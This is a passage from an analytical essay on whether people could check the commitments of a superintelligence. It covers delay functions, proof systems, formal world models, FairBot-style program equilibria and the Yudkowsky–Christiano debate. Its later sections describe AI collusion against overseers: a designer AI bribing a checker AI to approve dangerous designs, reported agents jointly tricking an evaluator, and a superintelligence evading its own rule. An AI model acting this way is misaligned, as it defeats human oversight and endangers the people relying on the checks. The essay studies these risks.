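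An honest answer passes the check because *z*^ℓ × *x*^*s* equals *x*^(*q*ℓ + *s*), and *q*ℓ + *s* equals 2^*T*. In the small example, if ℓ is 5, then 1,024 = 5 × 204 + 4, and 3²⁰⁴ leaves a remainder of 15. The reader finds that 15⁵ leaves 1 and 3⁴ leaves 4. Their product is 4, which matches the agent's claim. If *T* is a trillion and ℓ has 128 binary digits, the reader needs only a few hundred multiplications of large numbers.

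To pass with a false *y*, the agent would generally have to find a number whose ℓth power is the error, for an ℓ it learned only after announcing *y*. Cryptographers know of no feasible way to do that without the factors. (There is one harmless exception. The agent can get away with *N* − *y* in place of *y*, so practical systems treat the two as the same answer.)

The delay is measured in steps, so its length in years depends on the hardware. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that needed about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years.

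### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut. *RANDGENER* (2023), which uses the function to produce public random numbers, assumes, roughly, that if nobody can factor *N* efficiently, then no number of parallel processors can do the squarings much faster than doing them one at a time. The delay fails if factoring *N* is easy, and it could fail even if factoring is hard.

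In late 2026, results from AI systems gave some reason to doubt both beliefs. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported a cheaper way to factor the roughly 309-digit numbers in an old type of encryption key. Keys twice as long remained secure. On 2 December, US agencies announced that several AI companies had found results affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

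Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in mathematics that protects parts of the internet. The companies didn't say in the announcement which systems are weak, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they won't publish their methods. Both companies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and replaces systems such as factoring-based encryption. So there is no public evidence that anyone can factor a 600-digit *N*, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on nobody being able to.

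A large quantum computer could factor *N* in any case, using a method Peter Shor discovered in 1994, and a superintelligence would have plenty of time in 1,000 years to build one. But a delay function doesn't have to depend on factoring. It can instead apply a scrambling function, such as the ones that protect passwords, a trillion times in a row. Wesolowski's check doesn't work for that, but other methods can check almost any computation.

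### Checking a computation without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a large neural network consists of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about a trillion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the answer. To check that *A* × *B* = *C*, you pick a random column *v* of 0s and 1s, calculate *B* × *v* and then *A* × (*B* × *v*), and compare the result with *C* × *v*. This takes about 300 million operations.

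If *C* has a wrong entry, changing the digit of *v* that multiplies that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so they can be equal for at most one of those two values. You therefore catch a wrong answer at least half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing it is below one in a million, for less than a hundredth of the work of multiplying. The check needs whole numbers, since rounding would make the two sides differ slightly even when the answer is correct.

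Freivalds's reader still has to see every matrix. Modern proof systems reduce the work much further, roughly like this:

1. The agent runs the program and turns the full record of the run into a polynomial, a curve that passes through every number in the record.
2. It sends the reader a short fingerprint of the curve's values, which commits it to them.
3. The reader picks a few random points. The agent reveals the values there, and the reader checks them against the fingerprint and against equations that only a correct run satisfies.

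The method works because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If *d* is a trillion and the reader picks one of 2¹²⁸ points at random, a false polynomial has less than one chance in 10²⁶ of matching the true one there. The reader's work can stay small even when the program runs for a trillion steps, but the agent has to do much more work than running the program, often thousands of times more.

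This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because the agent computes the result and gives the reader evidence that the result is right. The evidence can't exist until somebody has run the program, so it can't help the reader foresee a choice, but people could require it before the choice takes effect. Under an agreement with a superintelligence, they might keep a short fingerprint of *f*, the agreed code, and let a machine act only on commands that come with a valid proof that *f*(*x*, *r*) produced them.

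They would need to control *x* and *r* as well. An agent that chose its own random draws could keep trying new ones until the agreed code gave the command it wanted. Public random numbers from a delay function would prevent this if everyone contributed to the starting value, since the delay stops the last contributor from calculating the result in time to steer it. False sensor readings would be harder to deal with, because the proof would be valid for whatever reading the agent put in.

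Real proof systems also contain mistakes. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, used an AI auditor to examine OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The auditor found a flaw in a library that such programs use for one kind of cryptographic check. The library did not properly test a value supplied by the person making the proof, so a dishonest person could make a false equation look true. The proving system itself was sound, and it would have correctly proved that the flawed library had run and accepted the equation.

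The underlying cryptography may be weak too. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash uses short proofs to let people withdraw money without revealing who deposited it, so some proof systems already in use may be unsafe.

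Even a perfect proof system would show only that the agreed code ran. If *f* returns "seize a planet in the human half" in some situation, the agent can correctly prove that *f* returned that action. To rule out such a seizure, people need a proof about every possible *x* and *r*, which might be far too long for anyone to read.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians faced a proof like that in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, wherever the function equals zero, the real part of its input is exactly 1/2, except at the obvious zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step,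 and came without a paper explaining it.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had then accepted the proof. Assuming ordinary set theory, formal proofs show that two of these checkers can't accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy, which malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't affect.

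*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads to check the exported proof, which fills about 62 gigabytes. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, so checking the proof doesn't require understanding why it works.

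Understanding the proof has taken longer. A written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, then admitted this was a joke. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. A 265-page guide for human readers, linked in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which leaves one essential estimate unproved.

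By checking a proof, people can be certain of a result found by a much better mathematician, even if they don't trust the mathematician and can't yet follow how the result was found. If a superintelligence offered a proof that its code had some property, a laptop or a small data centre could check it. Löb's theorem wouldn't interfere, because the checker would examine the actual proof. The result would cover every case, unlike an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves.

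But the checkers were comparing the proof with a statement that people already understood. Anthropic included Lean proofs when it released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Lean confirmed that the proofs established the formal statements, but that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. If a formal statement differs from what the paper claims, a correct proof of it doesn't support the paper's claim.

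### Writing down "keeps the agreement"

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a couple of lines to state in Lean because mathematicians had already defined everything in it. Nobody has defined "does no harm" or "leaves the human half alone" that precisely. You could start by listing forbidden commands and proving that *f* never produces any of them, but that proof would be about the code alone, and the agent could still send a polite letter that persuades a mine's owner to hand over the mine.

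So the property has to mention what happens after the command, which means describing the world. If *W* is the set of ways the world might respond, people would want a proof that

for every *x*, every *r* and every *w* in *W*, the result of *w*(*f*(*x*, *r*)) is acceptable.

Both *W* and "acceptable" need exact definitions. If "acceptable" means that no matter leaves the human half, sunlight constantly violates the condition by carrying off mass, and so do probes that people launch themselves. If it means that people end up with at least as much as they would have had without the agent, somebody has to define what would have happened if the agent had never acted. If people sell a moon to the agent for a cure for cancer, the definition has to determine whether that was a fair trade or a seizure by persuasion.

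In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) think this work is worth attempting. They include Omohundro, who had listed "revealable source code" as a tool for agreements in 2009. They propose a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than that harm is impossible.

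They note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. They think systems with such guarantees could stay competitive with those without them.

Critics doubt the world model most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complicated to model well. Dickson thought people would at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

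A wrong world model can make a very strong guarantee nearly worthless. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall chance of disaster could still be as high as about 5%. Almost all of that comes from the chance that the model is wrong, which a better proof wouldn't reduce. In 1930, for example, a proof that the gases in early air conditioners were neither poisonous nor flammable would have left out their effect on the ozone layer.

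Supporters reasonably reply that the model doesn't need to be exact, as long as the real world is among the possibilities it includes. An engineer who doesn't know whether a river will rise by one metre or three can prove that the dam is safe for any rise up to five. But every possibility added to *W* makes the guarantee harder to prove. If *W* includes the possibility that a letter could start a war, nobody can prove that any letter is safe, so the agent can't send one.

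Another possible safeguard is to compare the world with the model while the agent runs, and hand control to a simpler system when they disagree. The dam could switch to a fixed schedule if the water rose faster than the model allowed. This helps when signs of a mistake appear well before the damage. The safeguard would be less useful against an agent that understood the model's mistakes better than its operators did, since the agent could act on one before anything looked unusual.

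AI systems could also write much larger world models than people can, but I think this is less promising than the Riemann proof suggests.

No program can confirm a description of the world the way a proof checker can confirm a proof from an author nobody trusts. People have to compare the description with observations, and a 17-million-line model could agree with every observation so far and still be wrong about something no agent has tried.

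The approach is most convincing where the world model can be small. Dalrymple has also directed a programme at ARIA, a British research agency, that planned to try it on tasks such as running electricity grids, where engineers already have good equations for most of what matters. A machine that reports whether a given mathematical statement has a valid proof needs an even smaller world model, since it outputs only a yes or a no. The superintelligence in *Honorable AI* has to find and stop every laboratory on Earth that tries to build a forbidden AI, so its world model would have to include how the people in those laboratories respond to threats, bribes and arguments.

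## Can a capable agent make itself predictable to a weaker reader?

A superintelligence that wanted people to trust it could choose a few important actions by a rule so simple that anyone could predict them, even if most of its behaviour stayed hard to foresee. A puzzle known as "agent simulates predictor" shows why a much stronger agent might gain by doing this.

### Two boxes and a weak predictor

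In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Otherwise, it left the closed box empty. Philosophers have argued about this choice since 1969, usually with a predictor that understands the agent almost perfectly. The AI researcher Gary Drescher described a version in which the agent is the stronger party. The predictor knows roughly how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has, but can't simulate it. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

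1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the closed box is full.
2. It now treats the contents as settled. Taking the open box as well adds $1,000 in either case, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't follow the agent's calculations, but it can work out steps 1 and 2 from what it knows about the agent. So it leaves the closed box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

A far less capable agent, whose code just tells it to leave the open box, gets $1,000,000. An agent built like Contrary, the program that defies predictions, could do worst of all. If the predictor leaves the closed box empty to be safe, the agent defies the prediction by leaving the open box, and gets nothing.

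People who favour taking both boxes can reply that the agent chose correctly, because nothing it did at that point could have filled the closed box. They may be right about the choice, but the agent's designer would still have made $999,000 more with a different agent.

The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate, either. Suppose it is right with probability *p* about either kind of agent. An agent that leaves the open box gets $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and one that takes both gets $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). Leaving the open box pays more on average when *p* is above 50.05%.

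Computing power alone doesn't explain why the stronger agent loses. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes Vladimir Slepnev's formal version of the problem, in which both sides rely on proofs. In one case, the agent can search every proof in ordinary arithmetic, while the predictor can search only short proofs but uses set theory, a stronger system. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. In the other case, the agent is limited to short proofs in set theory, and the predictor can search every proof in arithmetic. The agent now has less computing power, but set theory can prove that whatever arithmetic proves is true. This gives the agent a short proof that the prediction will match its choice, so it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

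The agent in the first case can work out the prediction but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. A commenter on the page concedes that taking both boxes may be reasonable for such an agent. A fixed rule would help it anyway, because the predictor would only have to read the rule.

### Programs that read each other

In an agreement, unlike in the puzzle, both sides can cheat. Game theorists often model this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

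In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. For example, CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own, so two copies of it form a program equilibrium. They get 2 points each, and a player who switched to another program would get at most 1. But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment in its code.

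A program could instead simulate the other to see what it does. But if both programs try this, each simulation has to contain another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove in ordinary arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

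Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". One can prove in arithmetic, using FairBot's code, that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for a builder to trust its successor, then implies that P is provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

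This FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) limits the proofs to *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Two FairBots still cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two such FairBots would cooperate, and none gave the correct answer with a valid argument.

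Critch's result also covers programs that are written differently and have different limits, provided that both limits are above some threshold. A weaker program therefore doesn't have to match a stronger one to cooperate with it. But the length of proof the weaker program must be able to handle grows with the length of the other program's code, which for a neural network includes all the weights. Finding a proof by trying every string of characters is also infeasible, because 64 symbols can form about 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 100 characters. The stronger agent could supply the proof, and the weaker one would only have to check it.

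What a reader does when it fails to find a proof also matters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program more trusting than FairBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it can't prove this even about a program that always defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. A FairBot too weak to find proofs misses chances to cooperate, but it never gets 0.

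Programs as short as the trusting program and FairBot, each about five lines long, can still behave in surprising ways. Two copies of the trusting program both defect if their limits are large enough, by the same argument that makes two FairBots cooperate. The outcome when the trusting program meets FairBot was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled it with a computer-checked proof. So people could read a superintelligence's commitment rule in a minute and still not know how it would work in practice.

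### Language models as readers

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can read such programs. Models were given the code of 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and had to say whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Replacing the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so it wasn't just relying on the names. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but these programs are far easier to read than a neural network's weights.

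The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each copy could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous code. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped, including through how their code looked. The copies told to deceive often wrote programs that seemed designed to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

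In an evolutionary simulation based on the scores, populations of cooperative copies and populations of deceptive copies were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so readable code was not enough to drive out deception. The programs also read each other's code much less after the first round, as the copies came to rely on their opponents' earlier moves. People who made a thousand-year agreement with a superintelligence would have no earlier rounds to rely on.

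*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. This avoids the search for proofs but gives up FairBot's protection, because an approximate interpreter can be fooled.

### A short rule in an unpredictable agent

Suppose the superintelligence in *Honorable AI* adds a rule to its code that forbids it from touching anything in the human half of the universe unless the people there ask. Everything else about it stays unpredictable, including how it finds hidden laboratories and what it builds in its own half.

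Readers would have to check that the rule controls the agent. In the box puzzle, a line of code that makes the agent leave the open box is useless if the agent can phone a friend and ask him to collect the $1,000. Readers would have to examine the rest of the code, not just that line, to find out whether the agent has a way around it. The engineer at the dam didn't have this problem, because the network could move the valve only by sending a number through the added instructions. A superintelligence that acts freely in the world could get around its rule in many ways, such as persuading people to act for it or building machines that don't contain the rule.

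They would also have to check that the agent can't remove the rule. In the puzzle, the agent gains $999,000 by having the rule when the predictor looks, and another $1,000 if it deletes the rule before choosing. So an agent's willingness to adopt a rule is weak evidence that it will keep it. The temptation is much greater in the agreement, where the agent gets half of the universe by accepting the terms and could get the other half by breaking them later.

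Requiring a proof that the rule will survive each rewrite would help only if the agent couldn't remove that requirement. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might keep the rule without being forced to. But people would have to find this disposition in its weights, which is probably no easier than finding out whether the agent is honest.

The rule's terms also have to cover the cases that matter. Unlike "leave the open box", "touch anything in the human half" doesn't refer to one well-defined action. A narrower rule, such as "send no machine across this boundary", is easier to define but would let the agent fire a laser across it.

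Another option is a rule that leaves the judgment to people, such as "switch off any machine that receives this signal". People don't have to define harm in advance, because they can send the signal whenever they object to what a machine is doing. They would still have to notice the problem in time, and the agent might talk them out of sending the signal.

Even a rule that passed all these checks would be useful only if the disclosed code was the code actually running.

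### Could people take part?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that humans can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, partly because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares this to three suspects whom the police question separately. Two know each other well enough to guess what alibi the other will invent, so their stories match. This makes the third suspect's story look like a lie, although the other two meant him no harm.

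Yudkowsky also thinks that people couldn't rely on one superintelligence to check another. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment by reading the designer's code, it has a strong reason to approve a dangerous design. People can't read the code well enough to discover the deal.

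Paul Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that early AI systems will probably be too messy for this, and would have to learn about each other by watching behaviour and using the same kinds of tools as people. This objection is reasonable for early systems but less reassuring about a superintelligence. AIs may also be able to work together without reading each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for the others.

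Another reply relies on simple commitments. The predictor in the box puzzle can deal with an agent it could never simulate, because it only has to understand one fact about how the agent chooses. People might deal with a superintelligence the same way if it could act only through a few channels and a short rule governed all of them. If it could act freely, people would still have to show that nothing else in its code gets around the rule, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that task.

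People could ask another AI to help them read the code. Christiano argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky doubts that this applies to a superintelligence's plans, because their effects depend on facts about the world that people don't know. Not knowing those facts is less of a problem when checking a rule about the code itself than when checking a plan to change the world.

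The helper might also collude with the agent. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. They warn that cooperation between AIs can mean collusion against the people relying on them. Giving a helper the agent's code could therefore also let it trust the agent to keep its side of a secret deal. Hiding the helper's code from the agent wouldn't prevent the deal in Yudkowsky's example, because the designer offers the deal to any checker that approves.

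People can reduce this risk by asking the helper for a checkable proof instead of an opinion, though a dishonest helper could still withhold a proof or keep quiet about a gap in the rule. Christiano also suggests training AIs to raise compelling objections to each other's proposals. This depends less on what the AIs want, but it requires people to recognise a good objection.

### What the agent loses

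An agent can also lose by being easy to predict. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes another game by Slepnev, in which a human plays an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets paid the number they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The agent works out what the human will write and chooses the best response. A human who knows this can write 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, since any other number would earn it nothing. The human, though the weaker player, gets nine-tenths of the money because the agent is sure to give way. If everyone knew that the agent always wrote 5, the human's best choice would also be 5.

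Self-driving cars face a similar problem. If other drivers know that a car will always brake for them, they can keep cutting in front of it, and its journeys take longer. A superintelligence that could never enter the human half might worry that a rival would build weapons there.

An unconditional promise also gives the other side less reason to keep its own. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. A superintelligence might likewise prefer to promise that it will leave the human half alone only as long as people keep their side of the agreement. But then somebody has to decide whether they have. If one person out of billions launches a probe into the agent's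 half, the agent might decide that the agreement is over. To know whether it would, people would have to predict its judgment, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

A rule without exceptions can also do harm when something unexpected happens. If a plague in the human half left nobody able to ask for help, the superintelligence would have to let people die. An exception for emergencies would let it save them, but would also give it a reason to find or cause an emergency.
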